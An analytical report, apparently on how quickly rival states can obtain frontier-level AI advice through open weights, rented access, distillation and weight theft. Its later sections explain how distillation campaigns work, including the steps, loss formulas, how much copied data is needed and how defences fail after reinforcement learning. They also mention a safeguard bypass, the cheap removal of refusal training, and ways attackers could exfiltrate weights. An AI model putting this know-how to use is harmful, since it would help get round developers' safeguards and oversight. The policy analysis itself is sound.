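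Tests may still unintentionally underestimate open models. UK AISI thinks its setup does so slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of each model. A government that depended on an open model would make that effort. An eight-month lag was therefore a defensible estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, though towards the high end. V4 Pro is also no longer DeepSeek's best model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reports that a version about a third of the size had overtaken it by September.

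### Forecasting, the missing measurement

None of these tests measures strategic advice. Forecasting tests come closest, but nobody seems to have published how far open models trail closed ones on ForecastBench or any similar test. The reports of AI matching superforecasters cover only the best systems, and don't show how much worse those systems would be if they were built on an open model.

The lag in forecasting may be long. The answers to questions about future events don't exist when a developer trains a model, so the lag should be close to that on private tests, which is 8 to 10 months. AI forecasting has also improved quickly. If the bots in Metaculus's contests gained on the professionals at a steady pace between spring 2025 and summer 2026, a bot eight months behind would have missed about half of that progress.

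On the other hand, there is a limit to how accurately anyone can predict events. If the best closed models are close to that limit, an open model several months behind may be only slightly less accurate. A rival can also put an open model inside the same kind of forecasting program, which may make up for some of the model's weakness. Someone could measure the lag fairly cheaply by running the best open model and a series of older closed ones in the same program, on the same questions about the future. Until then, the lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests seems the safest estimate for strategic advice, though there is a real chance that the true lag is shorter.

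### Whether open release will continue

A rival can count on this route only if companies keep giving away expensive models. Companies have a reason to stop once a model is good enough to sell, and some have already become less willing. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch lists Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way, although Alibaba had published the weights of a leading Qwen model in 2025.

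Other companies have moved toward open weights instead. Mozilla reported in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights, and that the US government had debated a ban and decided against it. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai released strong open models during 2026, with some help from distillation. Open release lets them win users abroad who might never buy a service from a Chinese company.

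Fear of misuse could change this. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with such skills. Pressure grew in October after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities, which led Lambert (2026) to revisit an earlier position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Governments have done little so far. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier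 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Withholding weights entirely would greatly lengthen the current lag of several months, whereas a two-week delay makes almost no difference to it.

The Chinese government may end up with the most influence over that decision. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and that new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. In this form the rules would add paperwork to open release without ending it. But officials could still refuse a licence, and Beijing might well do so for a model it considered a strategic asset.

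If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, the United States and China would be affected least. Chinese officials could still use models that Moonshot or DeepSeek didn't publish, and American officials have better ones. All the states that can't build a frontier model themselves would lose out. On 3 December the best open model was 93 days behind the frontier, but without the Chinese models the gap would have been 177 days. If American companies stopped publishing too, those states would have only the models they had already downloaded, and their lag would grow by a month every month.

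## Commercial access and models held back from sale

A state that finds open-weight models too far behind can pay to use a better one through the company that made it. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that when Google opened the model to paying developers and businesses in November 2026, prices started at $2 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $10 per million tokens of output. At those prices, an official could submit 100,000 tokens of documents, about the length of a novel, and get back a 10,000-token analysis for 30 cents. Google doubled the prices on 1 December, so the same job now costs 60 cents, and even a poor state can afford thousands of them.

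The leader's allies and most neutral states can start using a model on the day it goes on sale. The leader may have better data and staff, but it no longer has a better model than they do. Rivals usually can't buy access openly, so they have to get it through a third party.

### Regional rules and resellers

Anthropic's terms of service forbid the use of Claude in some countries, including China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) acknowledged that companies from those countries still had access, for example through subsidiaries abroad. The company therefore tightened its rules, and The Decoder reports that they now exclude any business in which firms based in an unsupported region hold more than 50%, directly or indirectly. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Shenzhen company, for example, can't use Claude. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT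 in China either, although RTÉ notes that some people there reach American chatbots through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

Buyers often get around these rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that sell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The Chinese AI companies that Anthropic caught using resellers wanted training data, but a buyer could just as easily use this access to get advice, including from a newly released model. When Anthropic released a new model, one of those companies, MiniMax, switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

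A foreign ministry would probably be harder to catch than MiniMax was, because Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive prompts that target the same skill. Fifty officials who each ask 20 questions a day would send only 1,000 prompts a day, on many subjects, and could easily pass for a consulting firm. Regional rules make a rival's access riskier and less reliable, but they probably delay it by days rather than months.

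### Why a government might not ask

A government with access to the best model may still be afraid to ask it about state secrets, because the supplier can read the questions. By default, Anthropic keeps customer data from its most capable models for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which the customer stores the prompts and answers and Anthropic's automated monitoring checks them there. Spies could then steal less from Anthropic, but its software would still examine every question. A false name gives limited protection, since Anthropic says it traced some of the fraudulent accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. Buying through a reseller lets another company read the questions, and a dishonest reseller could secretly substitute a cheaper model.

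Anthropic justified its ownership rule by pointing out that authoritarian governments can legally force companies to share data and help their intelligence services. Indian or Brazilian officials might have a similar worry about an American supplier.

The supplier, or its government, can also cut off the service. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor. The company shut off both models for everybody, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check all its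 users, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Willison, 2026).

A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it for 19 days without warning, though it could still have used Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every system that might call Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and prepare to reroute it. GovConWire reports that some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back days before the general return. During those days, the order left only Americans with access to a model that Anthropic had meant to share with foreign partners too.

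A cautious government could put its secret questions to an open-weight model on its own machines and rent a better model for everything else. Its advice on the subjects it cares about most would then be several months out of date. It could also disguise a secret question, for example by changing the names of the countries, but the rented model would then know less about the real situation and give worse advice.

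### How long early users had a model to themselves

Withholding a model from sale can give those with access a lead, because rivals can't rent it. In 2026, Anthropic and Google each gave selected organisations access to a model before everyone else.

| Model | First outside users | Start | General sale | Exclusive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners | 7 April | 9 June, as Fable 5 | 63 days (2.1 months) |
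| Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations | 2 June at the earliest | 9 June, as Fable 5 | At most 7 days (0.2 months) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cyber defenders | 28 October | 10 November | 13 days (0.4 months) |
| New Anthropic models under the November pause | None announced | – | No date | Unknown |

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the second group of these organisations, from more than fifteen countries. A week later, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. Fable 5 is in the same class as Mythos Preview but has safeguards that block or limit its help in areas such as hacking and biology.

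The public had Fable 5 for three days before the June order cut off access for 19 days, until 1 July. The order didn't cover Mythos Preview, so partners could keep using it while the public had nothing comparable on Anthropic's service. Counting those 19 days, partners who did so had this advantage for a total of 82 days, or about 2.7 months.

Vetted users have kept their privileges much longer in hacking and biology. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In December, almost eight months after the first partners got Mythos Preview, Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had vetted. By September, though, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete software attacks. The public version, Fable 5.2, is probably nearly as good for strategic advice, because questions about sanctions or troop movements should rarely trigger safeguards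 against hacking and biological weapons. Even on a test of scientific research in which the safeguards sometimes intervene, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

Gemini 4 Carbon's early users had exclusive access for much less time. Google announced the model on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It topped a leading index of AI models while only cyber defenders could use it (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Thirteen days later, anyone with a $100-a-month subscription could use it too.

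Anthropic's pause is harder to assess. In an essay on 30 November, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models because its *misuse classifiers*, programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Models already on sale remain available. Anthropic gave no end date and named no outside organisation that already had the new models, so it is impossible to tell how much exclusive use the pause will produce, or for whom.

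In the same essay, Amodei announced a second delay. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work. Unlike holding a finished model back from sale, delaying training gives nobody exclusive use of a better model. If the leader's best model arrives six weeks later and rivals keep working, the lead shrinks by up to six weeks. That is a large loss, since the best open model was only about three months behind in early December. Other American companies could make up some of the difference. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risks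 of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that.

No announced early user in these cases was a foreign ministry. Still, a couple of months of early access can be valuable. By early June, the first Mythos Preview partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. A government with a similar head start in strategic advice might finish a round of trade negotiations before the other side could buy access to the same model.

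### Internal use and early government access

A developer's own staff often have a model before any customer does. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the first partners did, and 105 days before Fable 5 went on sale. A government that began using the model when those employees got it would have had about three and a half months before a rival could rent something comparable.

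This single case may not be typical. Companies rarely publish when staff first get a model, and the version staff test may be worse than the one customers buy. The gap could also shrink if companies become more careful about internal use. Amodei writes that Anthropic recently limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access" to its models. More outsiders will therefore know about the company's models before they go on sale, which makes those models somewhat harder to keep secret.

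Some governments get models before the public does. Anthropic says it worked with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. People who test safeguards mostly try to make a model misbehave, and there is no public sign that either government used its early access to get advice on foreign policy.

It is less clear whether any government gets a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI says it rejected contract wording on refusals, which suggests the Pentagon wanted such a model. Fewer refusals could matter more than a few weeks' head start, because a model that won't discuss targeting or blackmail is of limited use to a military planner.

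### Selling or withholding

A withheld model earns little or nothing from the public, and it loses value every month as competitors improve. Companies need that revenue to train the next model, which may explain why Google's limited release lasted only 13 days. Anthropic's chief executive warned in September that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom on safety (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

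Investors may tolerate some delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the November pause. But one day's trading is weak evidence. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and a company with less cash might not be able to wait.

A government that wants a lead has a strong case for withholding models from sale. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the AI policy expert Chris McGuire estimated in July 2026 that China was six to eight months behind the United States. scaling01 projected a longer gap of 11 months for matching Mythos Preview. But Chinese officials could in principle have rented Fable 5 through a reseller about two months after the first partners got Mythos Preview. By selling Fable 5, Anthropic may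 have cut the longest possible American lead in strategic advice by more than half.

However, Anthropic paused its releases to prevent misuse rather than to preserve a lead, although Amodei does want to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. The company can resume releases once its classifiers improve, whereas a government that wanted to preserve a lead would have to keep even a safe model off the market until rivals caught up.

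It would also have to restrain every company near the frontier, because a rival shut out of Claude can rent a competing model. The US government partly did this in the summer of 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It lifted the order against Anthropic after less than three weeks. A longer ban would have cost the companies a lot of revenue, and allies who lost access might have turned to Chinese models.

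A government could get much of the benefit more cheaply by paying for a head start. If it bought exclusive use of each new model for two months, the developer would lose two months of sales, and officials would get about as long a head start as the first Mythos Preview partners had. The lead would end when the model was released generally, but by then officials might be about to receive the next one.

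## Training a rival model on a stronger model's answers

A rival that rents a model loses access when the seller closes its account, but it keeps the answers it has already received. It can train its own model on those answers, which gives that model some of the stronger model's skill. This is called *distillation*. The stronger model is the *teacher*, and the model trained on its answers is the *student*. Much distillation is ordinary business, as when AI companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions or sell customers the tools to do the same. The dispute is about competitors who use false accounts to distil models without permission.

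### How distillation works

Suppose a state wants its own model to give better advice in a crisis. Its developers could go through five steps:

1. **Choose prompts.** They write thousands of questions that exercise the skill they want, such as how to respond to a blockade under various conditions.
2. **Collect answers.** They send the questions to the teacher and save what comes back.
3. **Filter.** They throw out wrong, repetitive or muddled answers. They can check a computer program by running it. For other kinds of answer, they can ask the teacher or another strong model to do the grading.
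4. **Train the student.** They adjust the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.
5. **Add reinforcement learning.** The student attempts new problems by itself, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. The teacher can help again by judging which attempts succeeded.

The fourth step makes the fifth more productive. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that once a student model has imitated good answers, it can solve more of the hard problems and so has more successes to learn from.

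There are two ways to train the student. At each point in a text, a model gives every possible next word a probability. After "The minister should", for example, the teacher might give "wait" 60%, "negotiate" 30% and "threaten" 10%. Call the teacher's probabilities p and the student's q. One training objective compares the whole lists:

loss = sum over all words of p(word) × log[p(word) / q(word)].

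This is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The other objective uses only the word the teacher actually wrote:

loss = −log q(word written).

If the teacher happened to write "wait", the student learns to make "wait" more likely, but that answer doesn't show how the teacher divided the other 40%. Averaged over enough answers, both objectives push the student towards the same probabilities, but the second needs more text to get there.

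Paid interfaces normally return only text, so an outside copier has to train the student on the teacher's written answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that "distillation" originally meant training the student to match the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. Anyone who runs the teacher on their own machines can use either method. So if a Chinese company distils an American model and publishes the student's weights, every other developer can distil that student using its full probabilities.

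### What the American companies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer. In June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million, which SCSP dates to between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) raised the number of accused companies to seven.

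| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
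| SenseTime | – | No count |

The September figure for Alibaba overlaps with the June one, so they can't be added together. The periods also differ too much to rank the companies fairly. Still, the alleged copying clearly grew during the year. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so a stronger model's answers can start entering a rival's training data the day after it goes on sale.

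The companies generally get access through resellers, which SCSP and CNAS call *transfer stations*. According to CNAS, the biggest reseller of Claude access has made over 50,000 sales, and another station, CloseAI, lists "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses. Transfer stations also serve ordinary Chinese programmers and businesses, so much of their traffic is innocent and distillation is hard to detect. SCSP warns that a transfer station's existence doesn't prove that every customer is distilling. Some stations save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from such vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own station through a shell company.

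Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models', and kept the exchanges for training. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought Moonshot's Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person, but the request had gone to Claude. Another request, sent to DeepSeek and forwarded to Claude, contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Officials who think they are using a domestic model may therefore be sending secrets to a company in the leading state.

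All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest, and SCSP labels them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also favours export controls on chips and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. It says it identified the companies from network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't inspect that evidence. OpenAI has made similar accusations against Chinese companies, and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts without saying who was behind it.

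Anthropic's February and September accounts include no replies from the accused companies. SCSP reports that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips. CNAS cites two Chinese insiders who seem to accept that distillation is common. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, said that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm the practice in an interview. ByteDance is not one of the seven accused companies, and neither remark establishes what those seven did.

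### What the copied answers are worth

In one public example of distillation, DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on answers from its own R1 model. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each word.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
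|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten points of its teacher on every test. The smallest scored 13 points below the teacher on MATH but 51 below on AIME, so a copy can score nearly as well as the original on an easy test and far worse on a hard one.

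Epoch's estimates of how much computing power distillation saves vary widely between tests. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much computing power for pretraining to reach the same GPQA score, and more than a hundred times as much to reach the same MATH score. Epoch distrusts such large savings on single tests, so it looked for broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. From this patchy evidence, Epoch guesses that developers would need several times as much computing power to get the same results without distillation, but probably not ten times as much.

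Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation let a company get four times as much out of its chips, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times, making the company much more competitive but still behind.

Training a model this way takes relatively little text. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1 of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, if it had 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. At that length, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion. These cases may not be comparable, because Epoch describes DeepSeek's smaller models as learning from the full probabilities R1 gave to each possible next token, which a paying customer can't get. But the 800,000 written examples are also consistent with ordinary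 training on text, which doesn't need those probabilities.

Collecting the answers takes little time. Anthropic reports that Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, and at 10,000 tokens per exchange, a copier would need a little over three hours to collect as much text as the R1 students learned from, and three or four days to collect as much as MiniMax did. Training takes longer. Epoch uses three months as an illustrative length for a new training run, though a copier that already has a good base model could skip much of that. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, within about two months of the copying that Anthropic recorded in June and July, although it isn't clear how much of the copied data went into the model.

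### Whether distillation explains Chinese progress

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities extracted from American models. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch's index, Chinese models trailed American ones by 26 points in September 2023 and by three in January 2025. But the gap had widened to about nine points by November 2025, and SCSP cautions that "convergence does not establish causation".

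Chinese companies might have caught up for other reasons. They have capable researchers, who can learn a method without copying another model's answers. Epoch AI points out that several other companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1. Even here the two explanations are hard to separate, because one of those models was DeepSeek-R1. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused DeepSeek of "inappropriately" distilling OpenAI's models to train it.

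Measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody outside the companies has the data. The models' relative strengths are also weak evidence of the effect. Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding and science and further behind on abstract puzzles, but this may be because coding skill is easier to extract or because the companies spent their limited resources on skills they could sell.

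CNAS's best argument is that competitive companies wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help. That is good evidence that it helps, but not that it helps a lot. Distillation could save a company a lot of money even if going without it would set the company back only a few weeks.

Anthropic's new defences may show how much Chinese progress depends on copying. If it depends heavily on copying, and the defences have cut off most of it, the next Chinese models should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November only about two months behind the frontier, is too early a test, because Moonshot could have collected its data before the defences took effect. The result will be ambiguous if the companies find another strong model to copy.

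### Whether strategic judgement can be copied as well as coding

Coding suits distillation because a copier can easily check the answers. The copier can run each program the teacher writes, keep those that pass the tests, and later use the same tests to reward the student in reinforcement learning. A recommendation to offer a ceasefire has no such test, because its results may take years to appear and nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, so a copier could train the student on old questions whose outcomes the student hasn't seen. But a sound forecast of 70% looks wrong three times in ten, so outcomes are a much noisier filter than a program's tests.

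The copier can partly get around this by using the teacher model to grade answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude do this using written criteria. A student model trained this way on policy advice would learn to write advice that the teacher rates highly, including bad advice that the teacher rates highly by mistake. That may be good enough for a rival that only wants to match the leader's AI adviser, but the rival still couldn't tell whether the advice was good.

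Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. Current models usually write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are useful to a rival trying to copy the model, but American developers show customers only a summary of them or nothing at all. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports an Anthropic experiment in which a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, compared with 71.8% when trained on only summaries of the reasoning. The experiment does not show how well the student would have scored without any distillation.

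A determined copier may be able to recover that difference. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that some defences that seem to work straight after distillation fail once the copier adds reinforcement learning. In their experiments, data easily obtainable from current interfaces improved a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden steps did. However, reinforcement learning works best on problems with checkable answers, so it probably helps a copier less with strategic advice than with coding. On the other hand, a good policy memo explains its reasons, so hiding the steps behind it may conceal less than hiding the steps behind a program. There seems to be no published experiment on distilling strategic advice, so it is hard to know which effect is larger.

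Copying a stronger model's answers on other subjects may improve a rival model's strategic advice. Anthropic found that distillation could help a student model gain dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. Better general reasoning should also help a model advise on a blockade. Distilled models often recall facts less well, as Epoch AI notes of OpenAI's small models, but an adviser can look up many of the facts it needs. Distillation from a strong teacher would probably make the student a noticeably better strategic adviser, but leave it further behind the teacher in strategy than in coding. The student would be least reliable in unusual crises, for which the rival would have neither good examples to copy nor a way to check the answers.

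A rival copying a model's strategic skills would also meet fewer safeguards than one copying its hacking skills. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards hindered it, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Those safeguards should rarely affect strategic questions, although software that looks for signs of mass copying could still catch the rival.

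Distillation is of little use against an adviser that the rival can't question. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't sell to the public. A spy who stole 10,000 pages of a secret adviser's answers would have perhaps 7 million tokens, less than 0.2% of the text used to train the models distilled from R1. A stolen log of questions and answers could be a much richer source. If officials used a secret adviser as heavily as the Pentagon uses GenAI.mil, a few months of its log would contain more exchanges than MiniMax allegedly collected. Otherwise the rival has to wait for a comparable model to go on sale. A copier could start on Fable 5 only about two months after Mythos Preview was announced.

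### Defences and the American response

AI companies have concentrated on protecting their models' hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a restriction that stops customers from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common technique in distillation campaigns. For most of the models it covers, the restriction applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, but for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to all accounts that use Anthropic's API. The restriction forces some honest developers to rewrite their software. 许 adds that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and now charges for requests that its safeguards block.

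On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the new methods had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. A quotation in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) suggests the figure refers to reasoning tokens, so the cut in ordinary text may have been smaller. Even a 99% cut might leave a large distiller with enough data. If it applied to all of Alibaba's estimated 1.5 trillion tokens, 15 billion would be left, almost four times what DeepSeek used to train the R1 students.

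OpenAI reports similar progress. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an internal test in which attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an automated task is going wrong. A government that takes advice from a rented model might want to see it for the same reason.

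When a developer defends its model, copiers can switch to another, as Z.ai did. Blocking them also costs the developer revenue, because distillers are paying customers. According to 许, Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of their business. American companies have begun to share information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But CNAS found in June that uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law was slowing this sharing, and that xAI was not a member.

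The US government has mostly issued warnings. On 23 April 2026, the White House's science office found in a memorandum, NSTM-4, that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. The office promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold those entities accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. 何 (2026) reports two criticisms of the bill in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. The first is that it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies can change at will. The second is that it would let the government publish a list of offenders without enough independent evidence.

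The bill had apparently still not become law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) covered another proposal, which would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance on the problem. The House committees' report of 20 November still listed penalties for illicit extraction as a recommendation.

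Some officials and commentators want the Commerce Department to put distillers on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the department had not done so by mid-October. Listing them might not achieve much. Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons, and Anthropic still recorded millions of exchanges from the company that summer. According to CNAS, the department doesn't treat access to a model over the internet as a controlled export, so American companies may still be free to let a listed company use their models. CNAS recommends an emergency order forbidding this, but American companies would still have to recognise the banned customer, and transfer stations hide customers' identities.

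## Theft of weights and research methods

A rival can't distill an AI adviser that a government keeps to itself, but it could steal the weights. It would then have the whole model at once, even if the developer never meant to sell it. The government may not notice the theft, so its officials could go on believing they had a lead after losing it.

A thief also avoids the restrictions that a customer faces. The developer can't read the thief's questions or cut off access. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo this with further training. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team describes how a research group removed the refusal training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

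### Five classes of attacker

Much of the discussion of this kind of theft uses a framework from the American research institute RAND. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, mostly from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 *attack vectors*, or ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. Its nine categories include software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, physical break-ins and the recruitment of staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 vectors against real targets. Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, since an attacker can still bribe an engineer even if the software has no flaws.

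RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation. Each class has a matching security level that should usually stop it.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Resources for one operation | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
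| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, with limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a network with no outside connection |

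Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The higher levels also require several independent layers of defence, in case some fail: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Insiders are in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. A disgruntled researcher has far less money than a syndicate but starts with much better access.

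The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in several. RAND estimates that the strongest states can each mount more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but only a handful of class 5 operations. The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for one state's lead over another. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, and a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them.

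### Why the size of the file matters

Weights have one natural defence, which is that the file is very large. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up half a byte, which is a compact format, the file is 1.4 terabytes, or 11.2 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits (100 million bits) per second, copying it takes

11.2 trillion bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 112,000 seconds, or about 31 hours.

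| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to copy 1.4 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 19 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 31 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 130 days |

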